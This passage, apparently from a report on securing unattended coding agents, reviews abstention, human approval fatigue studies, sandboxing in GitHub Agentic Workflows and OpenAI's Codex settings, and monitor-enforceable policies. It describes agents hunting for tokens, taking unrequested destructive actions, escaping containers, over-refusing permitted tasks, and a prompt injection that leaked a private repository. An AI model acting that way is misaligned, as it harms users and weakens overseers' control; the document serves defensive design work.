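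One argument for abstention is that most tests of agents reward finished tasks, so an agent that guesses a missing detail correctly scores as well as one that checked. Kapoor and colleagues found that graders for web agents gave a score of zero both to an agent that abstained and to one that leaked a user's credit card. Such tests give developers little reason to build agents that stop when a detail is missing.

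Researchers tested whether abstention can work by running agents built on seven models through 144 simulated scenarios in personnel management and server operations. In 120 scenarios the agent should have stopped, and in the other 24 it had explicit permission to proceed. Instructing the agent to be careful gave erratic results. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the instruction raised the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent stopped from 53% to 83%, but cut the number of permitted tasks it completed from 19 of 24 to 1.

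An enforced check in the surrounding software did better than an instruction. It looked for missing details, confirmed the state of the system, and used a separate model to judge whether the user had authorised the action. With this check, agents stopped in 88% to 91% of the hazardous scenarios and completed 75% to 92% of the permitted ones. The exact rates matter less than the difference between an instruction and an enforced check, because several of the models are now old and there were only 24 permitted scenarios.

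These results don't carry over easily to an unattended run. In the permitted scenarios, the user had explicitly authorised the action in the conversation. The overnight agent has only its saved instructions, which don't count as consent under Anthropic's rules for scheduled tasks. A strict check would therefore find an authority gap every time the agent tried to publish. Of the three recovery steps, only a limited check of the system's state can finish without a person. The other two are asking for a missing detail and handing the decision to an operator.

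Abstention can make an overnight refusal more useful. The agent finishes its labels and updates, builds the package, and leaves a note that version 4.2.0 is ready but needs a maintainer's authority to publish. The maintainer who arrives at 9 then has one decision to make instead of a failed job to investigate. The release is still six hours late, which matters only if it was urgent.

### Whether on-call staff would solve the problem

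A company can put someone on call to answer approval prompts. Software teams already wake engineers when a service fails, and they could send the prompts through the same pager.

Waking a maintainer works well when requests are rare. If the library publishes one urgent release a month, waking someone for it is much better than refusing the fix or publishing it unreviewed. The request needs to give the maintainer enough information to decide quickly, and the system still needs a fallback in case their phone is off.

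Waking a reviewer works much less well for frequent requests. One of Zhou's agents at Nuro ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three change requests for the morning. If an agent like that sent a reviewer 8 requests an hour, it would wake them 56 times in one night. At that rate the reviewer is working a night shift. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, which a volunteer project is unlikely to manage.

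Reviewers in different time zones can cover part of the gap without night work. With three people eight hours apart, each working 9 to 5 on weekdays, someone is on duty for 120 hours a week. That still leaves 48 hours uncovered every weekend, so a request made at a random time waits almost seven hours on average, and a quarter of requests wait more than six.

Extra staff may also fall behind as people use more agents. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, models review work that grows by a fixed fraction $g$ each year while capacity stays constant. Multiplying the capacity by $\kappa$ delays the point of overload by

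$$\frac{\ln \kappa}{\ln(1+g)} \text{ years}.$$

At 30% growth, doubling the number of reviewers gains 2.6 years. If requests doubled every year, it would gain only one.

Naito studies patent offices, courts and peer review, where anyone can submit work and the institution can't control how much arrives, and assumes the growth rates. A software team can limit the load directly because it decides how many agents it runs and which actions need approval. It has less control where its agents respond to the public, as when the overnight agent reads every new issue.

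On-call review is therefore most practical when preventive controls already handle almost everything else and the few remaining requests are important enough to wake someone. Even then, a prompt answer at 02:50 helps only if the maintainer, who has just woken up, notices what is wrong with the release.

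## How often human reviewers catch a dangerous action

A maintainer who answers immediately may still approve a dangerous release, so a team that relies on human approval needs to know how often reviewers reject such releases.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports the largest direct test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

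Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and 910 approved it. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. With a sample this large, chance alone would move the testers' refusal rate by only about two percentage points either way.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same regardless of session length. Approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, is the obvious explanation for the testers' drop, but Anthropic doesn't say whether each tester saw the dangerous command at a random point in the session, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

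Fatigue explains only a small part of the misses. If all the testers had done as well as the fresh ones, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed about 874.

### What a person adds to an automatic reviewer

A team could combine human approval with a second model so that a person can catch what the model misses. Anthropic reports that testers refused 6 commands that auto mode allowed, while auto mode blocked 800 that a tester approved.

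| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If a refusal from either auto mode or the tester had stopped a command, the number stopped would have risen from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. They caught 6, so some commands probably looked harmless to both.

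This may understate what a person could add, because the testers answered every prompt themselves, and a person who saw fewer requests might read each one more carefully. But even if that person caught 17% of the commands auto mode allowed, the total would rise only to about 957, or 91%.

### Limits of the tester study

The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. A maintainer who would have to clean up after a bad release would probably check more carefully, and would also know which commands are unusual in that project. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual, but probably not enough to offset these differences.

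Each tester saw only one planted command, so the result could mean that everyone catches about one dangerous command in seven, or that one person in seven catches nearly all of them and the rest catch almost none. In the second case, a team could gain a lot by choosing its reviewers well. The article also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts wear people out and that auto mode is the better option, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. Anthropic had written earlier that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

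Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The sessions came from users who were working on their own projects and had agreed to share their data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that caused serious harm, such as deleting rows from a production database. With auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

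People did much better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people from outside the software industry allowed or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was travelling. Participants blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

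The requests in that study were short and in plain language, and each participant saw fewer than 50. Participants should have refused more than a third of them, so they had good reason to stay suspicious. A maintainer who approves releases also sees few requests, like Yan's participants, but those requests are technical and almost all harmless. Neither catch rate therefore applies directly to the overnight agent.

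### What users approve in everyday work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It gave a figure of 93% in an earlier article. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people are careless, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of single permission requests. This suggests that people do read an agent's proposal when it covers the whole task and they can compare it with what they wanted. But the 39% figure doesn't measure how often users catch dangerous actions, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. They might also approve a dangerous plan as easily as a dangerous command.

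Even so, the difference is a reason to ask people about the purpose and scope of the work instead of each command. A maintainer can easily say whether the overnight agent should prepare a release, but will find it much harder to say whether one of the shell commands it runs is safe. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, nevertheless finds that most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, the least informative of the formats it examines.

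In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about how often they approve seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said they often do so for at least one type. The share was 61% among those who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A team therefore can't assume that developers who review code carefully will also review actions carefully.

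Developers who knew about the risks were not more cautious. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much each developer used agents. The survey relied on self-reports from a non-random sample.

Other people stop answering prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had either switched to the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* studied 290 incident reports about agents and files, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists the user's review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt had told the user too little. (A few reports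 involved both.)

### Reviewing finished code

A maintainer who reads a finished change in the morning has more time and more information than someone answering a prompt at night. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested people in roughly the maintainer's position. They had 36 participants complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in two. They warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

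The participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required checks, but in 23 of those the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in 5 of those they didn't recognise what it showed.

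Participants spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they recognised the defect, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 on the others. Programming skill seemed to matter too. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six or seven people in each group. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. The overall rate of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%.

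Psychologists described the underlying problem long before language models. As Dissanayake and colleagues recount, Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while taking away the practice they need to step in when the automation fails. Later researchers found that people watch reliable automation less closely, often called complacency, and tend to follow its recommendations instead of looking for independent evidence, called automation bias. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites related research in which computer users paid less attention to security warnings the more often they saw them.

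### A simulation of a tiring reviewer

If each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, asking about more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this in a simulation. A program called the guard gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. It allows actions that score below a threshold and escalates the rest to a simulated reviewer, who catches a dangerous action with probability

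$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(r_{\min},\; 1 - s \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr).$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, and $C$ is the reviewer's capacity, the number they can handle before they start to tire. After that, each request lowers their reliability by $s$, which Turan sets at 0.02, until it reaches a minimum $r_{\min}$ of 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, but has a 50% chance of catching one at the 50th request and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

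Turan labelled 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Eighty-three of the 125 were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Turan then varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through because either the guard allowed them or the tired reviewer missed them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
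|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, safety was highest when the guard escalated only some of the actions. When the guard leaves out a harmless action, the reviewer is less tired when the next dangerous one arrives. This works only if the guard is reasonably good at identifying harmless actions. If it chose at random, escalating everything would be safest under the formula, because even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, and nobody catches one that the guard has allowed. Kodathala and colleagues used a different fatigue model, also assumed, and similarly concluded that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones are those that matter.

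No people took part in Turan's simulation, and Turan chose the shape of the fatigue curve instead of measuring it. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught 17% even when fresh. The formula also doesn't let a reviewer recover after a break. Turan was the only person to label the actions. When three reviewers played by language models labelled the same 125 actions, they agreed only moderately, with one judging 87 safe and another 45.

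A real team therefore shouldn't treat 64% or 72% as a target. The simulation does show how escalating more actions could backfire, and the decline among Anthropic's testers makes its main assumption more plausible. Turan presents the result as a reason to run a study with people.

### Limits on review load

The simplest remedy is to limit how many requests one person handles before a break or a change of reviewer. Anthropic's figures suggest a limit well below 50, but they don't show when attention drops between the first prompt and the fiftieth. Turan proposes a guard based on how much each review is likely to help and how much attention the reviewer has left. Once the reviewer reaches the limit, the system should hold or refuse further requests, as it would if no reviewer were available.

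A limit may not help much on its own, since most of Anthropic's fresh testers also missed the dangerous command. Yan found that people who saw fewer prompts were not more careful. One group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or be asked about four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18. Yet they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that answered every prompt. The comparison is imperfect because the participants' own rules determined which requests they saw, but it is evidence against assuming that people read more closely when they see fewer prompts.

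The amount of human review available also limits which agents a team can use, and how many. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%. A team with few reviewers should compare agents on how much review they need as well as on accuracy.

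### Planted test cases

A team can measure its own reviewers the way Anthropic's vendor measured the testers. The approval system occasionally shows a request that the reviewer should refuse and records the answer. It must never run the action, even if the reviewer approves it. The result shows how many dangerous requests of that kind the reviewer misses, which an approval rate does not show.

Estimating one reviewer's miss rate takes many tests. A reviewer who refuses 20 planted requests in a row could still have a miss rate of about 14%, because someone with that rate would refuse all 20 about one time in twenty ($0.86^{20} \approx 0.05$). Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below 5% would take 59 refusals in a row, or nearly 3,000 requests if the system planted one test in every 50. A small team would do better to pool the results of all its reviewers or test them more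 often.

Planted tests might also make reviewers more alert. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. This evidence is weak because the second figure comes from only six people. If the effect is real, telling reviewers immediately when they miss a planted request would help only briefly, so the team would have to keep repeating the tests.

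Participants improved from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after seeing which of their solutions had failed. Practice may explain some of the gain. Their confidence hardly changed, which is a reason to measure reviewers' performance instead of asking them how carefully they check.

### Better evidence for the reviewer

Reading an approval prompt more carefully won't help a reviewer if the prompt doesn't show what the action does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt for `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it lets the script run whatever code it contains. The reviewer needs to see the command's effect on files, or at least the script's contents.

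Showing reviewers the agent's code changes seems to help. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who read line-by-line comparisons of the agent's code were less likely to approve four types of action without close review. These included destructive commands and changes to pipelines or production settings. The survey doesn't show that the comparisons made developers more careful, because careful developers may also be the ones who read comparisons.

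Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts show whether the action can be undone. They also suggest letting reviewers reject the agent's whole approach instead of a single step, which could save them from refusing several versions of the same idea. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a tool shouldn't stop asking because of them. For finished code, Dissanayake and colleagues suggest stating what the passing checks establish and which requirements remain untested.

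For version 4.2.0, the approval page could list each updated dependency and show whether the new version runs code during installation and which of the library's functions the tests covered.

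## Removing access, secrets and network reach before the agent runs

The strongest preventive control is to withhold the permission, password or network connection that an action needs. If the agent cannot publish a release, nobody has to judge a release request at 02:50. The control works even if nobody notices the attempt, whether the agent is hijacked, makes a mistake or does more than it was asked.

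Removing access before the agent runs rests on two principles that computer scientists had written down by 1975 for large shared computers. Least privilege means giving each program only the access its task needs, so that an accident or attack does less damage. Fail-safe defaults means that a program can do nothing until someone grants it permission, which makes mistakes easier to notice. If the maintainers forget to grant a permission, a job fails and they find out in the morning. If they instead list what the agent may not do and forget an entry, everything works normally until someone exploits the gap.

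A team can apply both principles by hand, reducing each token's permissions and moving secrets from one job to another. In June, GitHub (2026) released a public preview of Agentic Workflows, which does much of this by default.

### How GitHub limits an agent, step by step

In an ordinary pipeline job, every process can access the same files, passwords and network. That suits fixed scripts but not a program that strangers can influence. According to GitHub's *Under the hood*, the designers assumed that an agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't, and would misuse the channels it was allowed to use.

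The maintainers begin with a text file in two parts. The body contains plain-English instructions for the agent, and the header holds settings such as which tools the agent has, which addresses it may contact and which kinds of change it may propose. A compiler turns the file into a normal GitHub workflow with a fixed series of jobs. According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler rejects invalid settings and ties outside components to exact versions. In strict mode, which is the default, it also rejects a header that gives the agent write permission or uses a wildcard for network addresses. GitHub explains that maintainers can later edit the body without recompiling, but changes to the header take effect only after recompiling.

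When the workflow starts, the agent runs in a container, an isolated group of processes on the runner. The container acts as a sandbox, restricting the files, network and commands the agent can reach. Coding agents often fail in a bare container because they need compilers and other tools, so GitHub gives the agent read-only access to the runner's own programs. It also hides selected folders by placing empty ones over them.

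The agent's token can read the repository but not change it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) expresses this as a condition that must hold at every moment $t$ of the agent's run:

$$\text{permissions}(\text{agent}, t) \cap W = \varnothing,$$

where $W$ is the set of all write permissions. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting agents to tools.) Maintainers can check the permissions by reading the compiled file before the first run.

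The agent also needs a key for its model provider. GitHub keeps this key in a separate container, the API proxy, and routes the agent's model requests through it. Another container holds the credentials for outside tools. An agent that searched its environment variables for tokens, like the one in Anthropic's incident log, would not find the model key. But GitHub warns against relying on the proxy to tell the agent apart from malicious code in the same container, so such code might still use the key without seeing it and run up a bill until the job ended.

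All other traffic passes through a firewall that allows connections only to listed domains. Maintainers can list single addresses or ready-made bundles, such as the one for npm, the main JavaScript package registry. The firewall checks only where data goes. Registries accept uploads as well as downloads, so data can still leak through a listed registry if an attacker has an account there.

The agent proposes changes through staged writes, in which a separate job with its own permissions checks each proposal and applies it. When the agent calls the tool for opening a change request, the tool checks the format and adds the proposal to a file, without changing the project. After the agent finishes, a second model scans the file for leaked secrets and malicious code, and write jobs start only if that model returns "safe".

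The write jobs then run fixed checks in a fixed order:

1. Does the proposal have the right form for a permitted type of change?
2. Has the agent stayed within the maximum number for that type?
3. Can the job clean the text of harmful content?
4. Do its links lead to permitted domains? (The job removes those that don't.)
5. Is the target repository one that the maintainers allowed?
6. Do references to other items, such as a parent issue, lead to something real?

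The job makes the change only after these checks pass. Its token covers only the types of change it handles, so a job that applies labels can edit issues but not code. If a check fails, the job rejects the whole proposal. Under GitHub's specification, exceeding the limit on the number of proposals causes all of them to be rejected, so an agent that proposes four change requests when the limit is three gets none.

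GitHub considered human approval as an alternative but rejected it, arguing that manual gates create bottlenecks and defeat the purpose of automation. This is a fair objection to approving every label, but a weaker one to approving releases, which are rare.

### What still holds when a layer fails

GitHub groups these controls into three layers. The top layer, planning, sets the order of the jobs and checks proposed changes. The middle layer, configuration, determines which container gets which credentials and connections. The bottom layer, the substrate, consists of the runner's operating system, the container software and the firewall, which enforce the separation.

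If the top layer fails because the maintainers permitted too many types of change or a filter missed a harmful link, bad content can reach the project. But the agent still has no token that can write, and the labelling job still can't change the code, because the middle layer determines what each token can do.

A mistake in the middle layer is harder to contain. If a maintainer passes the publishing password into the agent's container, the bottom layer can't detect the error. It still keeps the agent out of the other containers, so the model key stays secret. It also still forces the agent's traffic through the firewall, so the agent can use the password only at listed addresses. If the registry is listed, however, the agent can use the password to publish.

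A flaw in the bottom layer is the most serious, and GitHub acknowledges that the guarantees above it may then fail too. An agent that escaped its container might read the model key and contact any address. It still shouldn't find a write token, because only the later jobs receive one, and on GitHub's own runners those jobs start on fresh machines. The agent could tamper with the file of proposals, but the later jobs would still filter it. A team that runs all the jobs on one machine of its own loses much of this protection, since an escaped agent could leave something on the machine that affects the next job.

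### The overnight agent under these limits

To move the overnight agent to this system, the library's maintainers would have to declare every kind of change the agent may make. GitHub's *Example* describes a similar maintenance agent and explains that the system blocks any action the agent's author did not list. The maintainers might declare labels and change requests but not releases.

Their first attempt would probably fail. By default, the write job blocks any change to a package manifest, the file that lists a project's dependencies, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. GitHub does this because a hijacked agent could use the manifest to bring in malicious code. But the agent must edit the manifest to update dependencies, which is one of its main tasks. A failed code change also cancels any other changes still waiting, so some of the night's labels could be lost.

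The maintainers can open up just the files the task needs. In a JavaScript library, the relevant settings might look like this:

```
network:
  allowed:
    - defaults
    - node
safe-outputs:
  create-pull-request:
    max: 3
    allowed-files:
      - package.json
      - package-lock.json
    protected-files:
      policy: blocked
      exclude:
        - package.json
        - package-lock.json
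```

The last setting takes the two files off the protected list, and `allowed-files` confines the agent's change requests to them. The agent can then update a version number but can't include an edit to the library's own code in the same change request. If an update requires changes to that code, a person has to make them.

The effect on the harms from earlier in the example is uneven.

| Possible harm | Under these settings |
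|---|---|
| The agent publishes a release | Impossible, because the maintainers did not declare that action |
| The agent uses a publishing password it finds | Impossible, provided that nobody puts the password in its container |
| The agent deletes a colleague's branch | Impossible by default |
| The agent rewrites its own workflow file | Impossible, because the file is not on the list of allowed files |
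| The agent floods the project with change requests | Capped at three per run |
| The agent applies wrong labels | Capped at the number the maintainers set |
| The agent proposes a malicious dependency | Remains, until someone reviews the change request |
| The agent's description of a change is misleading | Remains |

"Impossible" here assumes that the layers work and that nobody changes the settings. For example, two options, both off by default, let the agent choose an exact branch name and let the write job delete and recreate an existing branch with that name. GitHub offers them for branches that a team reuses. With both on, if an agent mistook a maintainer's unfinished branch for its own, the write job could delete the maintainer's work.

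Releases would also become possible again if the maintainers declared that the agent may start another workflow. The default limit would then be one start per run. That limit offers little protection because one bad release is enough to reach every user, so the maintainers would still want the release job to wait for a person's approval.

The cap on change requests is more useful. The default is one per run, and the maintainers have raised it to three, which gives a nightly agent at most 21 a week. The write job opens them as drafts, and the agent cannot override that. It also refuses any that alter more than 100 files or exceed 1,024 kilobytes, unless the maintainers raise those limits. But the cap applies to each run, so if the maintainers started the agent whenever someone opened an issue, an attacker could get up to three more change requests by opening another issue.

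A cap can also block work the maintainers want. If five dependencies need updating and the agent proposes five change requests, it exceeds the limit and none go through, so its instructions should mention the limit. A stranger could also open an issue that persuades the agent to propose too many labels, and the project would lose that night's labelling. This would do much less harm than a malicious release, but anyone who can open an issue could attempt it.

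Splitting the agent in two would reduce several of these problems. One agent would read the public's issues and only apply labels, while the other would update dependencies and never read issues. A stranger's issue could then no longer influence a change request, and a refused code change would no longer cancel the labels. The second agent would still read outside text, such as the release notes of the packages it updates, so prompt injection would remain possible.

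A dependency update that moves to a compromised version of a package can pass all of these limits, because its change request has the right type, size and files. The maintainer who reads it in the morning has to notice the problem, with only the tests to help. By default, those tests don't start automatically for change requests from Agentic Workflows, so the maintainers have to set that up. The specification accepts a related risk, that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits, and recommends monitoring and periodic review.

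Agents that can read private material may also leak it. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes a demonstration in which an agent with permission to read private repositories and post public comments disclosed a private file. Read-only access to the repositories does not prevent this kind of leak, because the agent only has to read the file and post it through a permitted channel. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports the researchers' advice to limit permissions to what the task needs and to restrict what an agent can publish.

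GitHub explains that, by default, the agent can read only its own repository and public ones, and needs extra authentication to read other private repositories. Strict mode also rejects any setting that turns off the guard against private data reaching public places. The library's code is already public, so the overnight agent has little to leak unless the maintainers give it access to something else, such as a private repository of unfixed security reports.

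### How OpenAI limits its own coding agents

OpenAI (2026) published the settings its staff use for Codex, its coding agent. The settings cover the desktop app, command line and code editor on employees' computers, so a person is usually nearby.

| Control | GitHub Agentic Workflows | Codex at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to files | A later job checks proposed changes and applies them | The agent edits files directly, but only in permitted folders |
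| Network | Listed domains only | Listed domains pass, banned ones fail, and unfamiliar ones need approval |
| Credentials | Separate containers hold them | The operating system's password store holds them |
| Going beyond the limits during a run | Not possible | A user or a second model can approve it |

The last row shows the main difference. On GitHub, a domain that the maintainers forgot to list stays blocked until someone edits the header and recompiles the workflow. At OpenAI, Codex can request permission to leave its sandbox, and either the user or an automatic reviewer decides. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of internal use in which most actions needed no such request, with 9,280 of 10,000 staying inside the sandbox.

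Forgotten settings cause less lost work under OpenAI's arrangement, but the limit is only as strong as whoever answers the requests. GitHub's is a better fit for the overnight agent, because nobody is there to ask and a wrong refusal wastes only a few hours. OpenAI's is more practical for a developer who hits an unlisted domain mid-afternoon.

OpenAI also writes rules for individual commands. One lets Codex view and list change requests outside the sandbox without asking for approval, and another lets it inspect a Kubernetes system but not alter it. Other rules can block a dangerous command or require approval for it. Each rule specifies both the program and what it may do, so it grants very little access.

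Administrators set some of the limits as requirements that employees cannot override. The published example permits only two sandbox modes, one read-only and one that can write in the working folders, so an employee can't choose the mode that removes the sandbox. Web searches must use OpenAI's stored copies of pages, so Codex doesn't contact the sites itself.

### What the limits cost

An agent without secrets can do less, which GitHub calls a fundamental trade-off between security and usefulness. For example, if the library's tests needed a password for a test database, the agent couldn't run them in its container. It would have to propose the update untested and leave the tests to a later job.

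The limits evidently leave room for useful work. In GitHub's announcement, an engineering executive at the retailer Marks & Spencer describes using Agentic Workflows to maintain dependencies and fix vulnerabilities, and says that tasks which once took hours now take minutes. This is weak evidence of how much work the limits prevent, however, because a customer who found them too tight would be unlikely to appear in a product launch.

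Someone also has to maintain the lists. A new dependency may download files from an unlisted domain, or a routine update may exceed the size limit. Each repository that an agent may write to must be listed by its full name, because the system doesn't accept wildcards there. The specification is a working draft, and GitHub warns that future versions may break existing set-ups. A volunteer project with one agent can probably keep up, while a company with hundreds of workflows may need staff to do it.

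Logs make the network and tool limits easier to adjust. GitHub records network activity at the firewall and tool calls at the gateway, so a maintainer can see which blocked request caused a failure and decide whether to allow that domain. OpenAI uses its logs to find out how often the network limits block or interrupt Codex and where the settings need adjusting. GitHub also offers a preview mode that simulates the proposed changes without making them. The maintainers could run the overnight agent in this mode for a week and correct the lists before letting it make real changes.

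### People who loosen their own limits

The 1975 principles also included a warning that people apply protection correctly only if it is easy to use. The behavior of coding agent users supports this. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

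A rule of this kind can be harmless, such as one that lets an agent list change requests without asking, which OpenAI also allows. But many rules permit too much. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as `python` or `node`. An interpreter runs whatever program it is given, so an agent that may run any `python` command can delete files or send data over the network without further permission.

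Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all active users, about 48% of users had a rule that permitted practically anything, and almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote at least one that broad. If they are shares of those who wrote a rule, the figure is about 24% of active users ($0.48 \times 0.495$). Either way, a large share of users have settings that look restrictive but restrict very little.

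Others drop the checks altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions began in the mode that skips permission prompts.

Trębacz and colleagues saw the same habits inside OpenAI, where one would expect people to know the risks. A "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One had set a rule that always let Codex start a second copy of itself with the safeguards off. Trębacz and colleagues attribute these habits to friction. The default mode stops for mundane network calls and simple scripts, so users either write broad rules or switch to Full Access, where the environment enforces nothing and only the model's training restrains the agent.

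These figures describe people at a keyboard who want to stop the interruptions. Maintainers of an unattended agent aren't interrupted, but they have a similar motive to loosen its controls when a job has failed for the third morning in a row and the quickest fix is to set the protected files to "allowed" or remove the cap. There is no comparable count here for pipeline settings, so we can't assume that half of all workflows are this loose.

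One way to resist the pressure is to have someone else make the decision. OpenAI's requirements do this for the choice of sandbox, but a ban on Full Access doesn't by itself prevent a broad `python` rule, which lets commands run outside the sandbox. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code to run, until the user leaves that mode.

Agentic Workflows stores the limits in a file alongside the code, so the project's history shows who loosened them and when. A project can also require a second maintainer to approve any change to that file. By default, the agent can't change the file itself, because the write job blocks edits to the workflow folder. If the maintainers lifted that protection, they would still have to set up a separate credential with permission to change workflow files, because the ordinary job token can't push those changes.

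## Fixed rules and data-flow designs, and what they cannot anticipate

The overnight agent has to keep some permissions, because its job is to label issues and propose updates. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is allowed to take there. Developers can limit those actions by checking each one against fixed rules just before it runs, or by building the agent so that text written by strangers can't determine which actions it takes.

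### Rules checked before each action

A pre-action rule takes a proposed call with its arguments and returns "allow" or "deny". The library's maintainers might let the agent apply only labels that already exist, update only packages already in the manifest, and move only to versions that have been public for at least a week, so that others have time to discover a malicious one. A token permission can't express the last two rules, because they depend on the package and the date.

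Besanson tested a gate of this kind in a simulation of an agent that buys supplies. When the rules were exact, no purchase broke a hard rule. When Besanson made the checks unreliable, violations rose with the checks' error rate but not with the number of chances to break a rule. Besanson acknowledges that the gate can only stop what its rules describe correctly. If a rule misses a class of harmful purchases, the gate will approve them and the record will show no violations.

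A rule also needs something other than the agent to enforce it. Many developers write their rules in an instruction file that the model reads, such as Claude Code's `CLAUDE.md`. Wang, Li and Tian, in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that in 5 of 14 production systems, the rule layer depended on the model obeying it. A prompt injection can override such a rule, so the rule doesn't count as a preventive control.

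### Which policies a monitor can enforce

Some policies are beyond any program that only watches actions and blocks them. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which. Let $\sigma$ be a run, meaning a sequence of actions, and let $p(\sigma)$ mean that the run is acceptable. A monitor can enforce a policy only if three conditions hold:

1. The policy judges each run by itself. A set of runs is acceptable exactly when $p(\sigma)$ holds for every run in the set.
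2. Nothing that happens later can repair a violation. If $\neg p(\tau)$, then $\neg p(\tau\sigma)$ for every continuation $\sigma$.
3. Every violation shows after finitely many steps. If $\neg p(\sigma)$, then $\neg p(\sigma[..i])$ for some $i$, where $\sigma[..i]$ is the first $i$ steps of the run.

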